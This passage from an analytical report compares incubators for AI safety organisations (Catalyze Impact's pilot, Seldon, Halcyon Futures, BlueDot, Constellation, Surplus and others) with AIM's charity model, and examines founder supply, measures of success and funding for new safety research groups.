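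Seven of the eleven organisations had only one named founder, which is surprising in a programme built around finding a co-founder. AIM had the same problem with its companies. Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta of Lyra Research had been planning very similar organisations, but after the announcement they started Coordinal Research together. This is the best evidence that pairing worked, and Mehta credited the programme's co-founder matching, among other things. Counting these two, 11 of the 16 founders had a partner. Catalyze aimed for three in five participants to find a co-founder and still be working with them four months later. It is not clear how many of the pairs met through the programme, or how many participants left without an organisation.

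The LessWrong commenter had predicted that new organisations would cluster in popular areas. That was partly right, since two organisations wanted to automate safety research with AI agents and two were working on safeguards against uncooperative AI systems. But few incubators would have picked whole brain emulation or simulated social instincts, and an AIM-style research process might well have rejected both for lack of evidence. A research stage would have tried to find out whether they were neglected opportunities or poor ideas.

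The later reports cover seven of the eleven projects. These seven became six organisations, all of which had found some funding, though none of the reports mentions the AI Leadership Collective running its planned fellowships. Catalyze's mid-2025 update did not mention Netholabs, More Light, Anchor Research or Aintelope, but it only gave examples, so the omission is no sign that any of them had closed. None of the reports mentions a closure.

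Funding in 2025 does not show that an organisation was still running in late 2026. Luthien's founder, Jai Dhyani, said that within three months of the programme he had enough money to keep going for more than a year. If he spent at the rate he expected, Luthien would have had to raise more in the second half of 2026.

When Catalyze reported, Luthien, Wiser Human and the two projects behind Coordinal had also raised only about $315,000 from the circle, out of the $1.4 million they had asked for between them. Coordinal's share was slightly less than the average seed grant in AIM's recent cohorts, and Wiser Human got about a tenth of that. Catalyze chose to highlight these three organisations, so the others may have raised less from the circle.

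### How participants and funders judged it

After the online phase, 66% of participants rated their time in the programme as at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing, and 85% did after London. Some of that rise is probably because people who found no partner or lost interest would have left at the checkpoint, before the second survey.

In mid-2025 Catalyze Impact also reported that participants estimated the programme had sped up their "founding journey" by about 11 months on average. By that autumn it had changed the claim slightly, saying that the programme had either made an organisation possible or brought its progress forward by 11 months on average. People who have just finished a programme are poorly placed to know how long they would have taken without it, and they may be generous to an incubator that introduces them to donors.

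Even if the figure is accurate, Catalyze can take credit for only 11 extra months of work from an organisation that would have started anyway, minus what the founders and donors would have done in that time. The gain would be larger for an organisation like Coordinal, which Mehta could not imagine existing without the programme, and smaller for TamperSec, which had already started.

The founders say they mostly learned how to run an organisation. Dhyani had "no idea how to build a company or a non-profit" when he started. Francesca Gomez of Wiser Human valued the candid weekly feedback from mentors, the contacts in London and the documents she could reuse in larger grant applications. Mehta valued time to build prototypes and meet funders. Cecilia Callas of the AI Leadership Collective said she gained a clear direction and confidence that she could have a career in AI safety. Catalyze took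 all of these elements from AIM except the feedback on founders' thinking. An incubator is unlikely to publish complaints, so its testimonials are more useful for showing what helped than how much it helped.

Catalyze had set itself harder targets before the pilot began. It wanted at least 30% of the organisations, which means four of the eleven, to raise more than $1 million each within a year. It also wanted them to produce good research within two years, by early 2027, such as four papers at leading machine learning conferences. Its 2025 updates did not report how many organisations had raised $1 million or how many papers they had produced. If Catalyze published its results against these targets, readers would learn much more about the pilot than they can from the satisfaction scores.

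One large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has assessed Catalyze since the pilot. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants that twelve assessors in three panels recommended to the investor Jaan Tallinn. Catalyze got $74,000, including an earlier advance of $40,000. The total was roughly one year's pay at the bottom of the range it was offering new staff that autumn. The three assessors on the panel for freedom-related projects recommended all of it, and the six on the main panel recommended nothing for Catalyze.

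The assessors were deciding where the next dollar would do most good, so a zero does not mean they thought the incubator was bad. The fund also cautioned that assessors had often looked at applications outside their own panel's subject. Still, the result was lukewarm for a round that gave out more than $34 million. Live Theory did better than its incubator, with $128,000 from two panels, though $70,000 of that depended on other donors matching it.

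### From cohorts to individual support

In autumn 2025 Catalyze announced that it would run several programmes a year from 2026, each aimed at a gap in the field. It advertised for one person to run them and another to find founders, and wanted both to work in the San Francisco Bay Area. The salaries offered were about $75,000 to $150,000. The bottom of that range was roughly the most that AIM had paid anyone the year before.

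Catalyze Impact also now argued that funding exists and that the main shortage is of talented founders. AIM's trustees had come to a similar view about their own programme. Catalyze's history makes the claim about funding hard to accept without qualification, because it had run its pilot on a fraction of the planned budget and its graduates had raised a fraction of what they asked for. Donors may have money but doubt that a particular new group deserves it.

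By March 2026, Catalyze had changed its offer again to concentrate on "highly customized" individual support, according to a copy of its website in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*. It helps founders choose a problem, introduces them to possible co-founders and mentors, and gives them access to grantmakers and investors and a stipend so they can work full time. They can start a nonprofit or a company. Catalyze also arranges private sessions with experienced founders and has held public ones, such as *Q&A with Jaime Sevilla on founding Epoch AI*, about a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

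Catalyze then counted about 15 organisations and said that most had raised at least $100,000. If the 15 include all eleven from the pilot, it had added only about four in the year since, which does not look like another full cohort. Individual support suits founders who are ready at different times, but it gives up AIM's pairing of people within a cohort, so a founder who comes to Catalyze alone now depends on its introductions to find a co-founder.

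Catalyze's new programme is closer to AIM's in one respect, because it helps founders look for the most important problem they could work on, whereas the pilot asked them to arrive with a plan or join someone else's. AIM is also moving towards Catalyze's approach by offering open problems in its 2027 animal round, but its researchers will still pick those problems before the founders arrive, while Catalyze works out the problem with each founder individually.

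## Other incubators for AI safety organisations

Between 2020 and 2023, before Catalyze ran its pilot, at least three groups tried to incubate organisations that reduce catastrophic risks, and all of them stopped or changed course. Several newer incubators work only or mainly on AI safety, and many of them draw more on the venture capital model than on AIM's.

### Attempts from 2020 to 2023

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project tested ways to get new organisations started from April 2020 to May 2021. Longtermists think that protecting humanity's long-term future is a moral priority, and many worry most about AI and engineered pandemics. Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran the project with funding from Open Philanthropy, and spent about $300,000 and two years of staff time on it.

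In one test fellowship, which cost about $80,000, ten people spent ten weeks looking for ideas part-time, with weekly coaching. Nine finished, in seven groups. Five groups applied for funding and three received offers, but only one person clearly accepted, taking $53,000 to research practical ways to protect people and make them more productive, such as better air quality. The funders preferred short grants with frequent checks because they did not fully trust the fellows to carry out their plans alone.

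In another test, the team first picked 15 ideas, then found a respected adviser for each and approached 50 possible founders. About a quarter applied, so some people were willing to take on somebody else's idea, as AIM's founders do. But only one idea got as far as an adviser assessing candidates. The others stalled because advisers lost enthusiasm, or because the ideas needed more development or more support than the team could promise. Most of the ideas had no more than a few paragraphs of explanation, far less than AIM's reports provide.

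The team concluded that strong founders and worked-out ideas were both scarce. Of more than 250 people who answered its survey, fewer than 25 had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and longtermist work. Most of the experts it consulted thought the best idea depended on who was available to carry it out.

The three founders advised against a general incubator for longtermists and against copying Y Combinator. An investor in a failed company loses only the investment, but a badly run project on a dangerous technology can do as much harm as the good it was meant to do. They preferred specialist incubators, each run by people who know one field. They also thought an incubator's staff should judge ideas for themselves, whereas Catalyze later planned to rely on a panel of outside experts.

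The project closed mainly because its staff left. One founder took another job, another went to graduate school, and the third did not want to continue alone. They admitted that some of them might have stayed if the work had looked more promising.

One reader of these conclusions argued that a shortage of experienced founders is a reason to have an incubator, noting that GiveWell's founders had not started anything like it before. Another replied that Dropbox's founders could become the leading experts on their product just by building it, because no experts existed yet. AI and biology already have experts, and learning by trial and error is riskier there. AIM's trouble finding founders for its dual-use research charity supports the second view.

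Around the same time, Kat Woods launched Nonlinear, which copied AIM more openly. Woods, then known as Katherine Savoie, had co-founded Charity Science Health, and she also lists Charity Entrepreneurship as an organisation she co-founded. Nonlinear planned to use a research process "similar to the one Charity Entrepreneurship used", then find founders and connect them with mentors and money. It would spend hundreds of hours evaluating ideas, and a panel of advisers would look for ways each one could do harm.

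Nonlinear hoped to launch dozens of charities. One of the first projects it listed was the Nonlinear Library, which uses text-to-speech software to turn written posts into podcasts. This is a useful service, but very different from a new research organisation. By October 2026, the directory in LessWrong's *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship* listed Nonlinear only for free coaching. It is unclear when or why Nonlinear moved away from incubation. The directory was not fully up to date, since it still included Founding to Give, which AIM had ended in June.

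In 2023 a team at Rethink Priorities tried a research process similar to AIM's. Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* explains that the team rated ideas by potential impact, cost, risk of harm, neglectedness, and how easy they were to pilot. According to Ben Snodin, who led the work, the team listed about 300 ideas, seriously considered 19, looked for founders for four, and found one founding team. The founders' project, due to start in January 2024, would prepare talented university students for careers in American AI policy.

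The work took about two and a half years of staff time between April and December. If a year of staff time cost $80,000, the launch cost about $200,000, close to AIM's spending per charity, before a starting grant of about $65,000. One launch is too few for a proper comparison, but cost alone does not explain why Rethink Priorities gave up.

Snodin gave three main reasons. First, money was harder to raise than he had expected. Funders doubted that incubators were what the field most needed, and some wondered whether founders do better with their own ideas. Second, AI projects needed founders who already knew the field, and many of the ideas needed an existing organisation to take them on. Third, the team found few candidates with the skills it wanted in its one full search, though it could not offer them much financial security.

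He also came to doubt the method of scoring ideas on weighted factors, which AIM uses to choose countries. His team had understood each project too little for the scores to add much to its first impressions. He thought it would have done better to learn in depth what the leading people in AI safety believed. He still listed cohorts like AIM's among the promising approaches his team had not tried.

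Snodin expected funding for AI safety incubation to improve within a year or two. Coefficient Giving, AIM's largest backer, has since begun looking for founders itself. Its *Project Tailwind* calls for "philanthropic founders" to start ambitious AI safety organisations, and describes talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder.

### Seldon

Finn Metz and Esben Kran founded Seldon, which held its first programme in San Francisco in 2025. Metz had worked in venture capital and private equity, and Kran had co-founded Apart Research, an AI safety research group. Seldon Labs is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It is an accelerator, since it mostly works with existing teams.

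Seldon Lab invited a small group of teams to its first round. The second round ran from January to April 2026 and was open to applications. Seldon had hoped for five to ten teams and advertised six for the closing demo day. One of them, Luthien, had already been through Catalyze's pilot.

According to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*, Seldon invests up to $500,000, apparently in each company. The share it takes in return is unclear. Founders bring their own ideas, though Seldon publishes a list of the kinds of company it wants and helps teams choose a problem and find customers. It does not advertise co-founder matching.

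Seldon reports that companies in its first round, including Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, together went on to raise more than $10 million and won contracts with xAI and Anthropic. In a comment on Seldon's Manifund fundraising page, Charbel-Raphael Segerie asked how much of this would have happened without Seldon.

In his reply, Kran credited Seldon with at least $565,000 of direct investment in the companies, about 6% of the $10 million. He also claimed credit for Workshop Labs' funding round, without giving its size, and for helping companies register as public benefit corporations. His largest claim was that Seldon had blocked an investor who might have had a 40% chance of ruining one company's mission within two years, a figure outsiders cannot check.

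He conceded that Seldon had influenced the companies' direction less than a nonprofit accelerator might have, because their founders held strong opinions. His reply suggests that Seldon gives modest help to companies that would mostly have existed without it. That help could still be very valuable if the companies matter for safety. Seldon's founders list the risk that some companies will drift away from safety problems.

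### Halcyon Futures

Mike McCormick left venture capital and founded Halcyon Futures in 2023. It combines a nonprofit with a venture capital firm, and The Delphi Podcast describes its approach as "nonprofit first, fund second". The nonprofit makes grants, advises people on changing careers and incubates new organisations, while the fund invests in companies.

Unlike AIM, which runs a cohort, Halcyon approaches people who have already succeeded in business, policy or academia and encourages them to work on the risks of advanced AI. According to Granted AI, a grant directory, Halcyon offers seed funding, introductions to co-founders, operational help and a board member. It is unclear how large its grants and investments are, what share the fund takes, or how often Halcyon supplies the idea for a new organisation.

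In Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*, McCormick wrote that in two years Halcyon had helped founders launch more than 20 organisations and companies and raise more than $300 million in further funding. The *Founder Toolkit* (2026), a list of resources for people starting AI safety organisations, names two of them: Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding them.

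The $300 million averages up to $15 million for each of the 20, about ten times the average for AIM's charities. But companies raise money by selling shares to investors who expect a profit, so the gap mostly reflects the difference between the two kinds of funding. A few companies could also account for most of the total.

Halcyon's contribution is hard to estimate because the accomplished people it chooses might have started something anyway. It may deserve most credit for persuading such people to work on AI risk, which McCormick's totals do not measure.

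### Short programmes and residencies

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit-style training group, has taught more than 10,000 people about AI risks since 2022. In autumn 2025 it began inviting the most entrepreneurial people from its courses to spend five days developing an organisation. BlueDot's *Announcing Incubator Week v2* reports that seven people attended the first round in London. BlueDot gave a £50,000 grant to one new company from that round, Exona, which works on pricing the risks of AI models.

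BlueDot's *Incubator Week*, which has moved to San Francisco, offers up to $200,000 in grants for a nonprofit or company within two weeks of a successful pitch. Participants need to know the field but do not need an idea, and they now usually bring a friend or colleague as a possible co-founder. They spend the first days working out how AI could cause serious harm and calling experts, then test solutions and pitch to BlueDot.

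BlueDot says its 50 participants have raised more than $10 million from outside funders. It describes several of the resulting projects, such as one to detect secret AI computing for treaty verification, but does not name them, so readers cannot easily check how the money was divided. The programme's five days are also very little time to choose an organisation to run for years. BlueDot partly makes up for the short time by asking people to bring someone they know, whereas AIM has to introduce strangers and give them time to work together.

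AI Safety Founders, a community that Metz also co-founded, tried introducing strangers in a two-week sprint in December 2026. An organiser explains in *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) that the group learned it had funding about a week before the start. The first two days of publicity brought five sign-ups, three of them spam. The team then emailed promising people directly and filled 30 places. The sprint shows that some founders want to meet each other, but the organisers had only days to choose participants.

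Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that houses more than 25 AI safety organisations, has moved away from AIM's approach. Its earlier incubator lasted four months and accepted people who had not settled on an idea. Its new Founders Residency, which runs from January to July 2027, takes three to six teams that already know what they want to build. Constellation argues that people exploring ideas already have plenty of support, and that the hard part comes later, when founders have a plan and perhaps some money but no staff or structure.

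The residency provides desks, a staff adviser, help with hiring, and introductions to funders making grants of $250,000 or more. It provides no money and takes no shares. Founders may start a nonprofit or a company, and may join without a co-founder. The residency addresses some of the difficulties that AIM's charities face after their seed grant, but it expects most teams to have found funding elsewhere. The new format has no results yet.

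Constellation also runs the three-month Generator Residency with the group Kairos, for individuals who want to build projects that support the field. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists two training programmes that came out of the residency, one for senior security professionals and one for technical people moving into policy.

### Surplus and the case for companies

Austin Chen of Manifund, the funding website that Catalyze had used, started Surplus in 2026 for people building software for the public good. It had places for about ten founders, who would spend three months in San Francisco from late July. It covers more than AI safety research, including tools that help people reason together and websites that explain AI risks.

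Surplus offers $100,000 through a simple agreement for future equity (SAFE), which turns into shares when the company next raises money from investors. The conversion values the company at no more than $2 million, so Surplus would own at least 5% before the new investors dilute its stake. Founders bring their own ideas and may meet co-founders in the cohort. A committed nonprofit might get a grant, but the organisers warn that they will try to talk its founders out of it.

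In their launch post, Manifund and Mox argue that companies learn quickly whether they are producing anything useful, can raise more money, and can attract better people by offering them shares. They also expect Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation to give away very large sums. That money has to pass through charities, but charities can buy services from companies or invest in them.

A reader pointed out that about half of the organisations the post held up as examples were nonprofits, or close to it. The argument about feedback is also weaker if a company's customers are charities spending donors' money, because a sale then shows what those donors value, much as a grant does. Surplus scheduled its demo day for 16 October 2026, so it is too early to judge the companies.

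### How they compare with AIM

| Programme | Who supplies the idea | Matches co-founders | Money for a new organisation | Legal form | Later support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | AIM's researchers | Yes, over about two months | Seed grant of up to $200,000 | Nonprofit | Mentoring, funding circles, AMP Fund |
| Catalyze (pilot) | Founders | Yes | Seed grant, target $50,000–300,000 | Either | Not clear |
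| Seldon | Founders, with suggestions | Not advertised | Investment of up to $500,000 | Company | Help with investors and customers |
| Halcyon Futures | Not clear | Introductions | Grant or investment, size not stated | Either | Board member, operational help |
| BlueDot | Founders, with help | Participants usually bring their own | Grant of up to $200,000 | Either, often nonprofit | Not clear |
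| Constellation (residency) | Founders, before they arrive | No | None | Either, mostly nonprofit | Some teams stay connected as affiliates |
| Surplus | Founders, with suggestions | Possible within the cohort | $100,000 for shares | Company, rarely nonprofit | Not clear |

Nonlinear and Catalyze both named Charity Entrepreneurship as their model. Rethink Priorities built a similar research process but did not present it as a copy. Seldon, Halcyon and Surplus draw more on venture capital, through their founders' backgrounds, their investments or both. Seldon sold a stake in itself through Manifund, using Y Combinator's standard agreement. BlueDot's programme grew out of its courses. Constellation explains its residency by the advantages of having many organisations in one building, citing Silicon Valley as an example.

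None of these incubators has clearly tried AIM's full combination of researched ideas and matched founders. Rethink Priorities researched ideas but ran no cohort, and Catalyze ran a cohort but left the ideas to its founders. Nonlinear planned to research ideas and find people to carry them out, but there is little sign that it did so on any scale. The closest current equivalent may be Atlas Computing, listed in LessWrong's directory. Like AIM, it supplies the idea. It identifies problems that nobody is responsible for, drafts milestones, finds early funders and recruits one expert to lead the work, whereas AIM pairs two generalists.

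The incubators' totals can't be added together because some organisations, such as Luthien, count towards both Catalyze's and Seldon's. Early funding is also a poor guide to whether an organisation lasts. In May 2026 Ronak Mehta published a postmortem of Coordinal Research, one of the funded groups from Catalyze's pilot.

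## Whether the method works for technical AI safety research

Coordinal Research set out to automate technical AI safety research, which is a long way from the vaccination reminders and fortified flour that suit AIM's method best. An incubator that wants to start research groups this way has to rely on five premises:

1. The field is held back by having too few organisations.
2. People who will not do the research can identify good directions for it in advance.
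3. An incubator can find able founders and pair them within weeks.
4. Funders can recognise success soon enough to act on it.
5. Money exists for the years after the seed grant.

An incubator may be able to work around one weak premise, as AIM did when it replaced set ideas with open problems for its 2027 animal round.

### Does the field need more organisations?

Marius Hobbhahn argued for more organisations in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), soon after he started Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them, based on his own hiring and on rejections he saw elsewhere. The low figure covers people who could contribute within a month, and the high one includes people who would need up to six months and a good mentor. Many of them would otherwise do no safety work, so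 he thought funders would lose little even if more than half of the new organisations failed.

He also pointed out that the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and the Apollo programme 400,000, while he estimated that 100 to 500 people worked full time on AI alignment. If solving alignment takes a similar effort and powerful AI arrives by the early 2030s, the field would have to grow tenfold every two years, and he doubted existing groups could manage that alone. He admitted that he was biased, since he had just founded an organisation.

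Ryan Kidd of MATS made a similar argument in 2025 in *AI safety undervalues founders*. One commenter also wanted more organisations but argued that a bigger field is the wrong goal. The field could grow by sending people to Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR.AI, which can absorb plenty of them, but the commenter thought this would do harm in many cases. Another commenter thought founders add most by working on neglected problems, and feared that incubators would instead lead people to start "the 5th evals company or the 4th interp lab", meaning one more group that tests models or studies their inner workings.

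In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Coefficient Giving (writing as lukeprog, 2025) said that no significant project was working on most of the activities that would help, mainly because funders received no promising applications. His examples included better specifications of how AI models should behave, security software for AI developers, and policy work in neglected countries.

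Coefficient Giving's attitude has changed since 2023, when a senior programme officer at the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, wrote of being "very uncertain" about how to approach seeding new research organisations. By September 2026, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* described helping to create missing organisations as part of the funder's job.

The evidence is therefore stronger for a shortage of particular organisations than for a general shortage. This favours AIM's approach over Catalyze's in its pilot, because AIM looks for missing organisations before it recruits founders.

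### Who should choose the research?

GiveWell could pool trials of vaccination reminders because they all measured the same outcome. Researchers in AI safety can measure how often a model lies in a test or how often a safeguard detects the lie. But nobody can run a trial that measures whether a technique makes a catastrophe less likely, so an analyst has to guess how well results from today's models will apply to future ones.

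Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns would-be founders that experts in the field disagree on fundamentals. The argument about MATS shows how widely they can disagree. One critic claimed that the programme had replaced nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems with people working on easy, useless ones. Kidd answered that the critic was referring to two mentors, that both did important research, and that experts in their field had advised on the decision. The critic later praised how well Kidd's team ran MATS but stood by the objection. If AIM asked these two people to assess a research idea, their answers might reflect their worldviews more than the idea's merits.

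Specialists also change their minds about their own subject. Neel Nanda is a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he described where sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable features, had disappointed. He also thought the field as a whole was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. An incubator that had built several groups around this tool on the advice of enthusiastic specialists would now need to change those groups' plans.

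A chosen topic can also go stale as its field changes. The Better Season Project launched 16 months after AIM began the research behind it, and farm loans in Kenya changed little in that time. In AI safety, however, Hobbhahn saw a gap for Apollo in 2023, and by late 2025 commenters were already complaining about a fifth evaluations company.

AI systems have also started to do some of the research. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to test other models for behaviour such as deception. A group committed to writing and running such tests by hand would have found that a free tool could do part of its work. Automating research is also a risky choice. Coordinal's postmortem appeared about 15 months after Catalyze's pilot ended, though the group may have closed for reasons other than its idea becoming outdated.

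Broad research problems last longer than specific project ideas. In 2023 Hobbhahn wrote that useful work was already possible in evaluations, interpretability and the oversight of AI systems too capable for people to check easily. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the company Mercor listed interpretability and oversight among the interests of the safety fund it announced in September 2026. It also listed newer topics, including models that escape from their test environments and models that notice when they are being tested. An incubator could therefore reasonably choose an open problem and let founders design the project and change it later.

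Outsiders are more likely to identify missing institutions than missing research agendas. In Project Tailwind, its call for founders, Coefficient Giving compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and incident investigators, and with finance, which has independent auditors. An outsider can see that AI has few equivalents, and founders can copy parts of the institutions in other industries. Even so, writing good project descriptions may be difficult. BlueDot publishes a list of projects it wants people to start with its seed grants. According to Manifund, all ten on the list in November 2026 were about biosecurity, and the AI safety ones were still to come.

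Hobbhahn replied that founders do not need a great research agenda at the start. He said they could spend a year replicating other people's work, extending it or taking on projects that larger groups want to outsource, and develop their own ideas as they learn. This may be a good way to train researchers, but it could easily produce another evaluations company when there are already several. Kidd suggested that if ideas are scarce, the field should run contests and programmes that generate many of them and accept that most will fail. His approach requires someone who can tell which ideas have succeeded.

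### Finding and pairing founders

AIM recruits generalists because its researchers have already done much of the specialist thinking. If founders have to choose and revise the research themselves, at least one of them needs to be good at it. One researcher who commented on *AI safety undervalues founders* recommended getting some experience in the field before founding a group, because a founder constantly has to judge what matters, has nobody to defer to and often gets no clear sign when a judgement is wrong. The researcher struggled to think of any organisation that had done well without at least one highly experienced co-founder, but had no objection to an expert pairing with someone from outside the field.

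Another commenter asked whether Apollo had anyone that experienced when it began. Hobbhahn believes people can learn to lead research by doing it, and knows many who have never led research but could run a project for three to ten people. Kidd thinks founders of research groups should often be leading papers, but founders of other kinds of organisation need less research skill. These views fit Catalyze's plan to match researchers with generalists, though seven of its eleven organisations ended up with only one named founder.

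The experienced partner is harder to recruit. Hobbhahn observed that people who learn to develop research agendas rarely start organisations because they usually join the big AI companies, which have more money, status and computing power than any new nonprofit. He did not see this as an argument against new groups, since their staff would be free to leave for a large company. For an incubator, that freedom is a problem, because its best founders will keep getting other offers.

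A rough calculation suggests that the pool of potential founders is small. Savoie guesses that fewer than 5% of people are suited to founding a nonprofit. If 500 people worked on alignment in 2023 and the field has since grown by 25% a year, the rate Kidd reports for working researchers, it now has about 1,000 people. Five per cent of that is 50, and some of those already run organisations. The share may be higher or lower among researchers, but Kidd suspects it is lower because people who worry about catastrophe tend to be cautious.

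Coefficient Giving is trying to recruit founders directly from the leading AI companies. It thinks many people, especially staff at those companies, could do more good by starting their own projects. It also moves quickly when it already wants to back someone. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. That is faster than any AIM cohort, but Coefficient Giving was backing one very accomplished person and did not have to match him with a co-founder he had never met.

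Pairing people who don't know each other probably needs more time. Hobbhahn suggested that two to five people work together for about six months on independent funding, then either make the group permanent or disband with no hard feelings. He thought MATS and similar programmes were good places to begin, since participants can see each other's research. An incubator could recruit small groups from such programmes and use its own weeks to teach them the skills they lack. In October 2026, BlueDot and Entrepreneurs First, which helps people start companies, announced a much shorter approach called Fulcrum. It starts with a seven-day remote challenge and can lead to grants or investment, but has no results yet.

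### Recognising success

Coefficient Giving tells founders to expect little feedback. A nonprofit can't use rising revenue as a sign that its work is useful, and a company's revenue may not reflect its effect on safety. One commenter on Kidd's essay argued that safety nonprofits get their main feedback from funders, AI companies and prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area. All three can reward work that does little for safety.

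AIM can check whether its vetting scores predict how well its charities do two years later. Without an agreed measure of success, an AI safety incubator cannot learn whether it is choosing the right people.

AI safety has no GiveWell, but several partial substitutes exist or would be easy to create. The timings below are rough guesses.

| Measure | Available after | What it would show | How it could mislead |
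|---|---|---|---|
| A grant from a second, unconnected funder | 1–2 years | Someone with other options thinks the work is worth paying for | Funders share advisers, opinions and sometimes donors |
| Use by an AI developer or a government institute | 1–3 years | The work solves a problem that somebody has | Developers may want it because it makes models more capable |
| Replication by another team, on newer models | Months to a year | The result is real and still holds | A correct result can be unimportant |
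| A prize for finished work | Months to a year | Judges value what the group produced, not what it promised | Judges may prefer topics they know |
| The verdict of a panel that both sides chose in advance | About 5 years | Critics and supporters agree on how the group turned out | It comes too late to guide early grants |

Renewed funding is the easiest of these to observe, but separate funders can share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, and $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round also came from him, although Jaan Tallinn created that fund and different people assess its applications.

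The lack of a grant is also hard to interpret. The fund's organisers acknowledged that they had not forwarded some applications that its evaluators wanted to support. They had also expected to recommend $2 million to $4 million through the fund's track for freedom-related projects, but recommended $31 million. A group's chance of renewal in that round must have depended partly on decisions that had little to do with its results.

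Use by AI developers is closer to the evidence that health evaluators rely on, because somebody outside the charity has changed what they do. But critics and supporters may disagree about whether the change is good. The critic of Kidd's essay expected many young founders to end up selling the big AI companies practice environments for training models, which are loosely related to safety, and guessed that this makes things worse. Another commenter thought such environments do some good, because they can train models to lie less and take fewer risky actions unprompted. Kidd knew of only two start-ups of this kind with roots in AI safety, compared with roughly 150 organisations that he thought promoted safety. Still, counting adoptions would treat a sale to a developer as a success even if the critic is right.

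I expect funders to underuse replication as a measure, because repeating someone else's work earns researchers little credit. Replication costs less than original research and can show within months that a technique has stopped working on newer models. It would also give new groups useful work in their first year, as Hobbhahn suggested. It cannot show whether a result matters, so funders would also need expert judgement.

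Prizes let funders wait until research is done, when it is easier to judge. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people, had paid $75,000 in prizes for existing research by the end of September 2026. Prizes do little for founders who need a salary first, so the fund also gives grants in advance.

Kidd had praised seven organisations that Halcyon Futures helped to launch. The critic was much more pessimistic about them and offered Kidd a bet, with a small panel that both sides trusted deciding in five years how the organisations had turned out. Such a bet would come closest to a real evaluation. An incubator could do the same for each cohort by asking a few sceptics and supporters to write down what they expect and what would change their minds.

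### Money after the seed grant

When Rethink Priorities gave up on incubation in 2023, money was harder to raise than it had expected. Raising money has since become easier. Manifund compiles estimates, in millions of dollars, of what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other.

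| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | about 32 | about 138 |
| Total | about 566 | about 1,850 |

The total has more than tripled in a year, although Coefficient Giving's figure also covers other catastrophic risks. By comparison, AIM's charities have raised $68 million since 2018.

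A research group costs more than a young health charity, but expected funding could support many of them. Hobbhahn proposed starting grants of $100,000 to $300,000 per person per year for groups of up to five. At that rate, a group of five would cost $2 million to $6 million over its second to fifth years. If an incubator launched ten groups a year, each year's groups would need $20 million to $60 million over those four years, or 1% to 3% of what funders expect to give in 2026.

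Established groups already attract far more than that. Coefficient Giving has given Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, more than $70 million over two years. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments that several funders made in 2025. Project Tailwind's smallest grant, $200,000, is as large as AIM's biggest seed grant. It offers up to $2 million at the earliest stage, up to $20 million at the next, and $200 million or more for organisations ready to grow.

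Small grants have been less reliable. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and it announced in August 2026 that it was closing. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million. Another new funder, grantmaking.ai, gave about $30,000 each to 33 of 581 applicants in a $1 million round that closed in July 2026. BlueDot now makes many small grants, but a new group without a well-known founder may still have trouble raising its first $100,000, even though the field expects to spend nearly $2 billion.

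Part of the reason is that few people are available to assess applicants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the next several years but depend on a tiny number of advisers who can check projects and find founders. Coefficient Giving has a reason to stress the shortage because it is hiring grantmakers, but the OpenAI Foundation's staffing also suggests one. The foundation has named only three people who work on its AI grants, and it offers no way to apply for the grants. An incubator that vetted founders well could save such funders a great deal of time, which may be a stronger argument for creating one than the surplus of applicants.

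The funding is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving accounts for over half of the expected total, and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, for about another eighth. A group that tests OpenAI's models might not want the foundation's money. To limit this kind of conflict, Coefficient Giving by default donates any shares it receives from the AI companies it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation. Hobbhahn blamed the 2023 shortage partly on the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor. Funding went from scarce to plentiful in three years, and it could become scarce again while an incubator's first groups are still young.

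### Savoie's case against new incubators

Donors and would-be founders often ask AIM whether they should copy its programme, and Joey Savoie usually advises against it. He argues that charities are held back by a shortage of mid-stage funding, a shortage of excellent founders, and the need for many things to go right together, and that new incubators rarely address these problems.

He thinks these factors multiply together, so a charity that gets nine out of ten key decisions right will often still achieve little. Many of the people who contact him want to run a "CE light", with the same elements as Charity Entrepreneurship but less of each. He expects this to lose most of the value.

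Suppose a charity's value is the product of ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1:

value = f₁ × f₂ × … × f₁₀

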